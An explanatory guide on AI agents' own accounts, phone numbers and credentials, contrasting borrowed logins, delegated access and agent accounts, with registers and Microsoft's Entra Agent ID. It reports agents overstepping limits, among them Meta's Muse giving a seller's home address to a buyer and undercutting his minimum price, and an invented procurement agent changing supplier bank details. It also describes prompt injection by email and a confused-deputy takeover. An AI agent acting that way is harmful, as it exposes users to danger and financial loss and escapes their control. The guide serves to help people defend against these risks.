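# Giving AI agents their own phone numbers, accounts and credentials

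## What it means for an agent to have its own identity

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as sending messages or using websites with limited human direction. Many of those actions require a login, so whoever runs an agent has to decide how it will sign in and under what name. Often the agent gets a person's password, or a key that several programs share. On 28 September 2026 Manus, an agent company founded in China and now based in Singapore, released an app called Cue. Constantin (2026), in *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email*, reported that each agent in Cue instead has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can send messages, pay within a budget set by the user, and take the user's calls and leave a summary in the app.

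Manus headed this part of its announcement "Every agent gets its own identity" (Releasebot, *Manus Release Notes*, 2026). In computer security, "identity" covers several separate matters, and an email address and a phone number settle only some of them.

### Accounts, credentials and what a login has to settle

An account is a record that a service keeps about one of its users, including what that user may do there. A credential is anything a user presents to prove an identity or a permission, such as a password, a key (a long secret string that a program sends with its requests) or a one-time code (a short number that a site sends by text or email and that works for a single login). A credential works for whoever holds it, so a thief with a stolen password can use someone else's account.

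A small firm that makes kitchen furniture might run an agent to buy its hinges and boards. The firm is the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. The agent has to log in to a supplier's website, enter the code the site texts to customers at each login, and email the supplier's sales desk.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, sets out separate questions about identifying, authenticating, authorizing and auditing an agent. For the furniture firm, identification means that the supplier can tell the purchasing agent apart from the office manager. Authentication checks that a login really comes from that agent. Authorization determines what the agent may do once logged in, such as placing orders up to a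 set sum but not changing the delivery address. Auditing records which orders the agent placed and on whose instruction. Getting one of these right does not ensure that the others are right. If an agent orders four hundred hinges when the workshop needed forty, it may have used the right name and password and a permission it really held, and only the audit record will help anyone work out what happened.

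### How organisations handled this before agents

The field that deals with these questions is called identity and access management. When a new employee joins, the IT department opens an account for her in a central directory, and her role determines which systems she can use. She signs in with a password and a second factor, a different kind of proof, such as a code on her phone, that is meant to stay secure even if the password is compromised. When she leaves, someone closes the account. Standards cover much of this process. OpenID Connect carries the result of a login from one service to another, and SCIM automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across many systems. The process relies on facts about employees that nobody needs to write down: each has one body, usually one phone, a boss and a last day of work.

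Ordinary software has to log in too. A backup program needs access to the files it copies every night, so an administrator gives it a key or a "service account". Since the program takes the same steps each time, the administrator can limit its permissions to what those steps require. Newer systems such as SPIFFE issue a short-lived certificate to a running program after checking properties of its process.

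Accounts and credentials that belong to software are called non-human identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million of them in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. That ratio covers every kind of software that logs in, so it doesn't measure how many agents there are. The paper also reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and others lend them human credentials. When programs share a key, the log shows that the key was used but not which program used it.

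Otsuka and colleagues also split non-human identity into four types. The model is the trained AI system, which may be identical for thousands of customers. The agent is a particular configuration of that model, with its own instructions, tools and credentials. The workload is one running copy on one machine. A delegated identity is a permission that traces back to a person or an organisation. Accounts and phone numbers like those Cue provides attach to the configured agent, so the furniture firm could replace the underlying model or completely rewrite the agent's instructions, and the supplier would still see the same customer.

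### Three ways for the purchasing agent to log in

In the first arrangement, a borrowed login, the agent signs in as a person. The office manager gives it her password to the supplier's site, or lets it work in a browser where she has already logged in. If the site texts a code to her phone, she passes it to the agent. The agent sends emails from her address. It can do whatever she can do on the site, and the supplier's records show her name on every order, including those the agent placed without her knowledge.

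Delegated access lets the manager authorize the agent without giving it her password. The agent sends her to the supplier's own login page, where she signs in and types the texted code herself. The page lists what the agent is asking to do, and she approves it. The supplier's login service then issues an access token, a string that lets its holder do stated things for a stated time, and the agent presents that token with its requests. The list of permitted actions and data is the token's scope. OAuth is the usual standard for this exchange. A token can also carry an extra field (called "act", for actor) that names the agent alongside the manager, so the supplier's log can show that the agent placed the order for her. The supplier has to have built support for all of this, and many small suppliers will have only a login page.

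OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are a widely available product close to this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer but reaches the user's affairs through apps the user connects. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

An agent with its own account is a customer under its own name. The firm gives it an email address at the firm's domain and a phone number, and registers it with the supplier. The supplier texts the verification code to the agent's number, where the agent's program reads it. This doesn't involve the manager's inbox or phone, and the firm can stop the agent by closing its account without locking her out of hers. The supplier's log now correctly names the agent but no longer shows who asked for the order, so the firm has to keep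 that record itself. Microsoft offers large organisations such accounts for agents, in the same directory as their staff.

A reviewer's week with Cue for the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体, *Cue一周实测*, October 2026) shows the main practical obstacle, which is that an agent's own account is useful only to the extent that carriers, payment firms and websites accept it. Email worked best. The agent flagged and summarised incoming messages and drafted replies that needed little correction. The phone number and the wallet never worked, because both required an international account that ordinary users in mainland China lack. The review acknowledges that Manus released Cue for users abroad, so the test does not show how well the product works in those markets.

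The same review compares Cue with Qianwen Go!, an Alibaba assistant that uses the customer's existing accounts for shopping, payment and travel. This gives the assistant immediate access to services people already use, but its mistakes directly affect their money and orders. Because Alibaba owns both the assistant and the shops, it is well placed to record whether the customer or the assistant placed an order. The furniture firm's supplier can't see who placed an order through a borrowed login.

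Operators can mix the arrangements. The purchasing agent might write to suppliers from its own mailbox and read the manager's calendar under delegated access. Having its own account does not make the agent a party to anything. It has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, and its identity derives from a person or an organisation, so the firm must still pay for the hinges.

### Why agents fit neither the staff routine nor the software one

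The most obvious difference is that an agent can be copied. The firm can start fifty copies of its purchasing agent from the same configuration, all with the same password, and have them work at once. The supplier sees one customer logging in from fifty places. The copies have no fingerprints to tell them apart, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that an agent is unique without tying it to particular hardware. Certificates for individual workloads distinguish the copies inside the firm's own systems, but they are of little use to a supplier that asks only for a password and a texted code.

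An agent also has no physical phone, only a stream of messages that a program reads. Ravi's *Phone & SMS* documentation, from a company that sells numbers for agents, includes a short command that extracts the verification code from the latest text. The same program may well have access to the password, in which case the second factor is no longer separate from the first.

An agent also decides for itself what to do next. Move the Needle's *Bird.com opens its communications network to AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer asking about a late parcel. In conventional software, a developer specifies in advance that a delay triggers a certain message. An agent with a goal and some tools might send an email today, check the order again tomorrow, and hand the case to a person if the parcel is still missing. An administrator who wants to grant only the necessary permissions therefore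 can't list the steps beforehand, a problem that Booth and colleagues put to the industry as an open question.

Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so even a sound proof of which agent has logged in does not guarantee what it will do next. A staff badge does not guarantee an employee's conduct either, but employees are also restrained by their contracts, the risk of losing their salaries and the courts. None of these restrains an agent, so its good conduct depends more on the limits built into its permissions and on the operator who set them.

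The last difference is that text can steer an agent. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, an email that appears to come from the supplier could ask the purchasing agent to send payment to a new bank account. People fall for such messages too. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, compares the risk with a theft from the crypto exchange Binance in which attackers posing as recruiters spent months winning over one engineer. With agents, however, attackers can repeat an approach automatically and at scale. Neely was writing about the launch of MachineMail, a service that gives agents inboxes and scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. He takes that feature as an admission that an agent's inbox is open to attack.

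How much new technology this requires is disputed. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents must be designed from first principles, because those built for humans cannot be extended far enough. NIST's planned project instead asks how to apply existing standards. NIST's approach seems more sensible for the furniture firm, since Otsuka and colleagues themselves find that OAuth works well for a single step of delegation, from one person to one agent. The argument for a new design is much stronger where agents delegate work to further agents across several companies. NIST has also left the supplier's side of the problem for later. Its first effort covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which is what the purchasing agent is to the supplier.

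### Who sells inboxes and phone numbers for agents

A small market for agents' own accounts had developed before Cue appeared. AgentMail, a San Francisco start-up, raised $6 million in March 2026 to sell email inboxes that a program can open with a single request. According to The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026), the company's chief executive claimed hundreds of thousands of agent users, tens of thousands of human users and more than 500 business customers, some of whom run purchasing bots that negotiate with vendors. The number of agent users is hard to interpret because inboxes are so easy to create. The company also said that some agents had found its site through web search and signed themselves up. AgentMail limits an agent's inbox to ten outgoing emails a day until a human verifies it.

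Larger firms have followed. Move the Needle reported that Bird, the messaging company formerly called MessageBird, introduced mailboxes for agents in July 2026 and in September opened its email, messaging and voice services to them, along with a mobile phone plan. Zoho's AgentInbox gives each agent a mailbox with its own revocable keys and audit trail, according to *AgentInbox for AI email automation* (Foroudian, 2026). Phone numbers are cheap. Twilio, a long-established supplier, lists US local numbers from $1.15 a month.

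AgentPhone, a two-person company founded in 2026 that sells phone numbers for agents, claims in its profile on the start-up investor Y Combinator's site, *AgentPhone*, that agents "lack identity" without one. But a phone number provides only a piece of authentication. It lets a website confirm that whoever is logging in can read texts sent to that number, but doesn't show who runs the agent or what the agent may do. AgentMail concedes a similar limit when it lists "credentials, reputation, and trust" as things it still plans to build.

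Vendors differ most over whether a person should have to take part. Notte sells a bundle of email address, phone number and password store, and Lucas (2025), in *Self-Sufficient AI Agents with Notte Agent Identities*, advertises that agents can use it to open accounts and pass text-message verification "without any human help". According to its sign-up instructions for agents, AgentPhone emails a six-digit code to the agent's human and buys a number only after the agent has obtained that code. This ties the account to a person's email address, though an agent with its own inbox could presumably receive the code as well.

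## Choosing between a person's login, delegated access and an account of the agent's own

Mailboxes and phone numbers are cheap enough that the furniture firm could give its purchasing agent both in an afternoon. Whether it should depends on the service the agent has to use and on what could go wrong there. Five questions cover most of it:

- Does the service's log show whether the agent or the person acted?
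- Can the operator narrow what the agent may do?
- Can the operator cut the agent off without locking the person out?
- Does the service support the arrangement at all?
- What does the operator lose if someone misleads the agent, or if it misunderstands its task?

The deciding question is often which options the service supports. A borrowed login works even on a small supplier's site that has only a login page, and it keeps the person's existing order history, saved addresses and negotiated prices. It does badly on the other four questions.

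### What a borrowed login gives away

According to Bank of America's help page *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing*, an app that has a customer's banking password gets the same access she has, and she usually can't choose how much of her information it sees. Some app makers store the password, so a break-in there could expose it, and the app can keep reading her account after she stops using it. The bank advises her to change her password to make sure the access ends. Every other person or program that used the old password then needs the new one. If three people in an office share a supplier login with an agent, cutting off the agent means giving all three a new password.

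Sharing a login also makes the log less useful. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls credential sharing a bad idea "in all contexts" because it breaks the link between an action and whoever took it. Security specialists call the property at stake non-repudiation, which means that someone who approved a transaction can't credibly deny it later. If the log shows an order for four hundred hinges under the office manager's login, she can't prove that the agent placed it, and nobody can rule out her claim that the agent did if she placed it herself by mistake. NIST thinks non-repudiation matters most for payments and health records.

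The same thing can happen without anyone handing over a password. Many people run an agent on their own laptop under their usual user account. The agent can then open any file and run any command that they can, and the machine records all of it as theirs. NIST objects to this on the same grounds and for practical reasons. An employer can't easily keep a central register of agents on individual laptops, and the set-up encourages people to leave long-lived keys in local files. NIST doesn't expect the practice to stop, since many developers prefer to work locally. It suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine where their commands can reach only a limited set of files and tools.

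### AI agents inside US bank accounts

On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large US banks were finding outside AI agents operating in their customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Customers had generally given the agents permission, a username and a password, which breaks most banks' rule that people must log in to their own accounts. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of the user's instructions.

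That last claim is the weakest, because Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity is what the user asked for, so they are poorly placed to say that an agent has exceeded its instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but that doesn't rule out agents that customers let in themselves, which account for most of what Mills describes. The report gives no count of agents or total for any money lost.

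The banks' underlying complaint is more convincing, because it follows from how a borrowed login works. The agent signs in with the customer's own details, so the bank has little evidence of whether the customer authorised it. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell authorised agents from those that had got in some other way. The bank ought to freeze the account if the agent is unauthorised, and perhaps leave it alone otherwise. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Bank of America*, warns that a bank may mistake the agent for a thief and lock the customer out.

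Several banks decided to block or restrict such agents. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that the bank would not give access to every outside agent (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). According to Mills, Morgan Stanley had begun blocking them, and Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share usernames or passwords with outside services, including AI agents (Keverenge 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). The bank warned that customers who share them are "responsible for activity resulting from that access". Keverenge points out that this warning does not override federal protections for genuinely unauthorised electronic transfers.

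Nobody yet knows how far those protections extend when the customer's own agent made the transfer. Wells Fargo told its customers in November that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting such losses to customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation. A customer whose agent pays a fake invoice could face a long dispute, and the bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Bankers discussed this gap at a conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*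 (2026).

### The seller whose address Muse gave to a stranger

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. Within a day he learned that a stranger had turned up outside his house late at night. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that Muse had agreed to a deal and given the buyer Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb wasn't there when the buyer arrived, but Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

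Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, and Robb had given the agent an "always allow" permission on his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. Formally, that is closer to delegated access than to a shared password, and Meta may well be able to tell from its own records which messages Muse wrote. But the messages came from Robb's account, so unless the app labelled them, the buyer had every reason to think he was dealing with Robb. With an arrangement like this, the service may be able to distinguish the agent from the person even when the other people in the conversation can't.

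Nobody tricked Muse, either. The buyer asked a routine question about where to collect the keyboard, and the agent had both the address and the power to accept an offer. Robb had assumed that it would check with him first. On another item, Muse seems to have suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged to Grantham-Philips. An agent can fail to follow an instruction about a minimum price, but Muse could not have made that mistake if Marketplace itself had blocked offers below the minimum. Giving Muse its own account would not have helped much, since an agent that knows its user's address can give it away from any account.

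NIST warns against relying too heavily on having the agent ask before each important step. Its post compares the danger with an existing attack on second factors, in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone repeatedly until the person taps "approve". A user whose agent keeps asking learns to click "allow" without reading, just to keep the work moving. Choosing "always allow" stops the interruptions but also removes the check. NIST adds that an agent that can question its user during a task can also ask for a password, and if the user provides it, the agent is again using the person's own login. Some AI companies are trying a "flight plan", where the user approves a list of intended actions at the start. This would have worked for Robb if the plan had listed giving out his address.

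### When borrowing a login is reasonable

Many consumer sites offer no way to use an agent except by sharing a login, so a customer who wants an agent to renew her library books must lend it her login or renew them herself. Standards bodies are looking at ways to issue agents credentials tied to a particular user, but NIST describes that work as being in its early phases. NIST also concedes that credential sharing will keep spreading among consumers unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". That concession is hard to reconcile with its verdict that sharing is bad in all contexts, because many consumers don't yet have a secure way to give an agent access.

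A more workable rule is based on what the account holds. Letting an agent borrow a person's login seems tolerable when the account has one user and little of value in it, and when that user can undo a mistake. She can also avoid sharing her password by signing in herself and letting the agent work in the open browser window, then end its access by signing out. Removing the saved payment card first and keeping texted login codes on her own phone limit the damage further.

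Bank accounts fail this test, and so does a person's main email account, even if it holds no money, because other sites send password-reset links there. An agent using that login can get into most of the person's other accounts.

### Delegated access, where a service offers it

Bank of America offers delegated access to replace password sharing. Customers can see which apps they have approved and what data each one receives, and they can remove an app without changing their own login. If a customer connects an app through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, her consent expires 365 days after she last gave it. An agent she connected this way and forgot about would lose access within a year, whereas one using her password would keep it until she changed the password.

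Delegated access doesn't yet cover every app or every task. Bank of America tells customers that if an app they use is missing from the list, the bank is still working with its maker. According to Mills, most US banks have authorised or are moving towards read-only access for agents, the kind that budgeting programs such as Quicken already get. A read-only agent can report that an invoice is due but can't pay it. That limit is sensible, but it might lead an impatient customer to give the agent her password.

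Permissions can also be too broad. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from a group of government cyber security agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The operator can choose only from the permissions the service offers. If a supplier offers a "place orders" permission with no option to set a spending limit, an agent given that permission can place orders of any size.

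Revoking a permission also doesn't retrieve what the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card will take in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Some of that information may belong to other people. An agent that reads its user's inbox also reads messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to it. Both problems also arise with a borrowed login, which will usually have let the agent see more.

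Delegated access produces a better log than either a person's login or an account of the agent's own. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for records that separate what a human intended from what an agent carried out. A log entry that names both the agent and the office manager partly meets this request. It shows that she had authorised the agent, but not how many hinges she asked for.

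Delegated access is therefore the natural choice for work that is done for one person and needs her data, such as finding a free hour in her calendar or checking whether a payment has arrived.

### What an own account is good for, and where it is the wrong choice

An agent's own account starts empty, so an outsider who misleads the agent can reach only what the operator has put there, perhaps a month of supplier emails and a modest spending limit. With a manager's login, the outsider could reach everything she has built up over the years. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the government guidance tells developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that runs them. A separate account suits ongoing work that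 belongs to a role, such as purchasing or a support inbox, and should continue when the person who set it up changes jobs.

An account of the agent's own takes more money and work to run, because someone has to register it, pay for the phone number and keep track of both. The service also has to accept the agent as a customer, and it may refuse. Having its own name can also gain an agent more trust than it deserves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* illustrates this danger with an invented case very similar to the furniture firm's.

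In that case an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. Then an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, which he uses to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the log correctly names the trusted agent's account and the actions look routine. Specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for him. Giving an agent its own account therefore protects the firm only if the account's permissions are narrow and someone reviews them after deployment.

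For some services, giving an agent an account of its own is the wrong choice because everything of value there belongs to a person or a firm. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2024) is between the bank and an account's owner, someone applying for an account, or an authorised representative acting on another person's behalf. A program does not easily fit any of these categories. A patient's page on a clinic's website is useful because it holds her records, which an account in her agent's name would not contain. A software licence issued to one named engineer may not cover a second user, whether a person or an agent. In these cases the agent needs delegated access. Where the service doesn't offer it, the agent can prepare the work and leave the last step to the person.

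A trade account is a less obvious example. The furniture firm may have spent years getting a discount and thirty days' credit from its supplier. If the agent signs up on the supplier's website as a new customer, it will probably have to pay list price in advance. The firm wants the agent to be a second user on its existing customer account, with a login in the agent's name but the contract still in the firm's.

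### The choice for the purchasing agent

The agent's three tasks are ordering, entering the texted code and emailing the sales desk. The table assumes an ordinary small supplier.

| | Manager's login | Delegated access | Agent as a second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the log show who acted? | No, every order carries her name | Yes, it can name both | It names the agent, but not who asked for the order |
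| Can the firm narrow access? | No | Yes, within the supplier's list of permissions | Only if the supplier sets limits for each user |
| Can the firm withdraw it without locking her out? | Only by changing her password | Yes | Yes |
| Does the supplier support it? | It works, though the terms may forbid it | Probably not | Often, if the firm asks |
| What can a misled agent lose? | Anything she can order or change | Whatever the permission covers | Orders up to its limit, and the data it can see |

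For ordering, the firm should ask the supplier to add the agent as a second user, with a cap on each order and no power to change the delivery address. The cap matters more than the separate name because it would block the order for four hundred hinges. Delegated access with the same limits would be better, because the log would also show whom the agent was acting for, but the firm can't count on a small supplier to build it. If the supplier allows only one login per customer, the agent can draw up the order and the manager can sign in and place it. This takes her a few minutes a week, and the orders recorded under her name are ones she placed herself.

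Where the texted code should go depends on whose login the agent uses. If the agent has its own login, the code should go to the agent's own number. Sending it to the manager's phone would give her a say in every login, but she would learn only that the agent is trying to sign in, not what it plans to buy. After a week of forwarding codes she would probably stop thinking about them, much as NIST fears with approval prompts. Her attention is better spent on orders above the cap. If the firm has to fall back on her login, she should type the code herself and not pass it on.

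Email is the easiest of the three. The firm controls its own domain, so it can open a mailbox for the agent without asking the supplier, and the sales desk can see from the address that it isn't writing to the manager. The agent can't read the manager's own inbox, which holds her payslips and password resets. Emails to the agent could still contain prompt injections, so it should have no means of paying anyone. The manager can pay the supplier herself from the firm's bank account.

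## Registering the agent and naming who answers for it

The purchasing agent will need a login at the supplier, a phone number from a carrier and a mailbox at the furniture firm's own domain. The supplier and the carrier don't know about each other's accounts, so only the firm can keep a complete list. If the office manager sets everything up and then changes jobs, her successor may find the mailbox but miss the phone number. A register of agents guards against this. The firm should write the agent's entry before anyone issues a credential, while the person who wants the agent running still has a reason to fill it in.

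For a small firm, the register can be a spreadsheet. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, recommends that organisations register every agent, even one that only answers public questions, and tighten the controls as the agent's abilities and the possible damage grow. It also recommends that they be able to reconstruct later which agents existed, what each could do and what each did, so the firm should keep old entries and date every change.

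### What the register has to hold

| Field | Entry for the purchasing agent | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | purchasing-01 | Two agents that both go by "Purchasing" look like one in the log |
| Purpose | Reorder hinges and boards for the workshop | Nobody can tell whether an order for office chairs is a mistake |
| Operator | The furniture firm | If a contractor or sister company runs the agent, a supplier with a complaint doesn't know whom to call |
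| Sponsor | The office manager, with the workshop head as deputy | Warnings reach nobody, and nobody decides whether the firm still needs the agent |
| Permitted systems | The supplier's site, up to the order cap, and its own mailbox | An administrator can't tell excessive access from intended access |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, unless the sponsor renews it | The agent keeps its access until somebody happens to remember it |
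| Outside accounts and numbers | Supplier login, mobile number, mailbox | The firm cancels the number while the supplier still sends codes to it |

The operator answers to outsiders, and the sponsor, a named person or group inside the organisation, is accountable for the agent's purpose and continued access. The register should also note where the firm keeps each password, but not the password itself, since a single list of every agent's secrets would be a valuable target for attackers.

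*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented case that shows several of these gaps at once. A team launches a procurement assistant on a tight deadline and, to save work, lets it use an existing service account with broad purchasing permissions. The assistant reads email, checks supplier terms and places orders unattended. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has bought items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the change automatically. The agent has no sponsor, and the evidence is scattered across chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

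A register would not have blocked any of those actions, because an entry that limits the agent to placing orders has no effect until someone sets the account's permissions to match. But the team would have had to write on the registration form that the agent would use another program's account, and someone might have objected. The auditors would also have known whom to call on the first day.

An agent can also lose its sponsor later, most obviously when that person leaves the firm. Enterprise Security Tech reports that government guidance on agentic AI warns of "orphaned agents" that keep broad permissions with no clear owner, and urges organisations to maintain a trusted registry of all active agents. The firm can keep departures from orphaning agents by adding a line to its checklist for departing staff to record which agents the person sponsors and who will take them over.

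### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's business customers keep their staff accounts in a directory called Entra. Entra Agent ID adds records for agents, so the same system can hold much of the register and control access.

An administrator begins with a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. In Microsoft's example, the blueprint for a "Sales Assistant Agent" records its name, the organisation that published it, the roles it might offer and the permissions that all its agents get, such as reading the signed-in user's calendar. A company using the assistant then creates a separate agent identity from the blueprint for each team, perhaps one for North America and another for South America. Each identity has a permanent unique ID and an editable display name. Because every identity is linked to its blueprint, an administrator can disable all the sales assistants at once, or withdraw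 one permission from all of them.

An agent identity has no password or key of its own and relies on its blueprint's credentials. When the North American assistant needs to read a calendar, its software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain an access token for that one identity. Because the agent has no password, an outsider can't trick it into revealing one, and if a key leaks, administrators can replace it on the blueprint without changing each identity. But a thief who stole the blueprint's key could request tokens for every agent created from it, so the company has to guard that key more closely than it would guard one agent's password.

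Some systems accept only user accounts, the kind that staff have. For these, a company can give an agent identity a second account, which Microsoft calls the agent's user account. The blueprint needs explicit permission to create one. Each agent identity can have only one user account, and nobody can move that account to another identity. With the right licence, the account gets a mailbox and file storage and appears in the organisation chart, and colleagues can mention it in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Deleting the agent identity also deletes its user account, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which documents a product still in preview.

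The user account has no password either. It can log in only with a token that Entra has issued to its parent identity, so a person can't sign in as the agent through the ordinary login page. Microsoft also bars the account from privileged administrator roles. Otherwise, an agent with access to the company chat could in principle be given the power to change everyone else's accounts.

If the furniture firm used Entra, this would cover the agent's mailbox but not its login at the supplier. An agent identity can't reach resources in another organisation's directory, and Microsoft's list of its basic components doesn't include accounts held elsewhere. The firm would have to record those accounts itself, and they would stay open if it deleted the agent from Entra.

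### What owners, sponsors and managers can do

Microsoft separates technical control of an agent from responsibility for its purpose. An owner has technical control and can change the agent's settings and credentials, appoint other owners and sponsors, disable or re-enable the agent, and delete it permanently. A sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent and gives the business reason when the agent needs more access. During a security incident, the sponsor may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected. The sponsor can disable the agent, or delete it in a way that an owner can reverse, but can't edit its settings. A manager is the person the agent reports to in the organisation chart. The manager can request access for the agent's user account but can't modify or delete the agent.

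The person who knows what the agent is for can therefore stop it without also being able to reconfigure it. In the furniture firm, the office manager would be the sponsor, and whoever looks after the computers, perhaps an outside contractor, would be the owner. A firm that small has little need for a separate person in the manager role.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on two points. The edition for its cloud in China says that an agent identity must have at least one sponsor when it is created, while owners and managers are optional. Elsewhere Microsoft writes only that agent identities "can have" a sponsor, so a company shouldn't assume that all its existing agents have one. The China edition also says that owners can re-enable a disabled agent but sponsors can't, then lists "enabling and disabling" among the sponsor's powers. A company should test whether sponsors can re-enable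 agents before relying on that restriction. Otherwise, a sponsor with a backlog of orders might restart an agent that the security team had stopped.

Requiring a sponsor doesn't guarantee a suitable one. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that person the sponsor, unless they hold one of the administrator roles for agents. That person may be a developer who only installed the agent and doesn't know whether the company still needs it. A group can also be a sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's powers. The agent then still has a sponsor if one person leaves, but a warning sent to eight people may get no answer. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent identity, though two named people seems a better number.

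### What counts as one agent

Before filling in the first field, the firm has to decide what counts as one agent and gets its own number. Suppose it wins a contract for a block of flats and starts twenty copies of the purchasing agent at once, each working through parts lists for different kitchens. If one copy orders four hundred hinges when the list says forty, how much the firm can learn from its log depends on what it counted as one agent.

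| One agent is | The log entry | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "Model X ordered 400 hinges" | Very little. The firm's invoice-checking agent runs on the same model and has the same name in the log |
| The configuration | "purchasing-01 ordered 400 hinges" | Which instructions and permissions applied, but not which of the twenty copies placed the order |
| The running copy | "purchasing-01, copy 14, ordered 400 hinges" | Which copy to examine, but not which list it was working on if it had several |
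| The task | "purchasing-01, task 212 (hinges, third floor), ordered 400 hinges" | Which request led to the order, but not which copy placed it if two shared the task |

The model is the worst choice, but it still belongs in the register, with a date. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker could replace an agent's approved model with another while the agent keeps its credentials. An approved model update could also change how the agent reads a parts list, and the firm would want to know whether the mistakes began on the day of the update.

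The coalition's paper proposes a unique identity that lasts for the agent's whole life and a short-lived identity for each running copy. The two are compatible if the lasting identity belongs to the configuration and each copy gets a temporary one derived from it. Thornton (2026), in *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, makes a similar proposal on behalf of GrokingClaw Labs, a small company that builds identity and monitoring tools for agents. That proposal has separate layers for the type of agent, the running instance and the task session.

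Layers are also right for the furniture firm, but a person only needs to write the entry for the configuration. Staff who had to fill in twenty forms every morning would soon stop filling in any. The program that starts the copies can number them and record the copy and task on each line of the log.

Entra leaves some of this choice to the customer. In Microsoft's example, an agent identity represents one team's assistant, so twenty copies running under one identity would share its ID. The firm could create twenty identities instead, but each would need a sponsor, and any copy that needed a mailbox would also need its own user account and licence. The supplier's sales desk would then get emails from twenty addresses about what it sees as one customer. It makes more sense to use one identity and record the copy and task numbers in the firm's own log.

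Agents are harder to count when they create other agents. At a recent meeting in San Francisco of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, two working groups discussed how OAuth identifies the software that asks for access. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the people who work on these standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. She says the information a service needs when an agent hands part of a job to a subagent depends on how the service will use it. The service may need different information to settle who is liable for a mistake, keep out malicious requests or give agents a more efficient way to order, and some of these purposes may not require identifying the agent at all.

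The hinge supplier, for example, needs to know that the firm authorized the order and will pay for it, but not which copy of the agent placed it. If the supplier also received the task descriptions, it could work out which contracts the firm had won. Flanagan is more concerned about individuals. Someone might use an agent to look for a new job, manage a medical condition and find out whether she can afford to retire. If the agent shows every service the same identifier, those services could link all three activities to her. That is a good reason to keep the detailed identifiers in the operator's own records and show each outside service only what it needs.

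Two agents need separate register entries if the firm might want to stop one and keep the other running. The purchasing agent and the invoice-checking agent therefore need separate entries, even if they share a model and a sponsor. The twenty copies mostly don't, because they do the same job with the same permissions. If copy 14 goes wrong, the firm can shut down that copy on its own machines, but it can't cut off that copy alone at the supplier, where all twenty use one login.

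### NIST's project on agent identity

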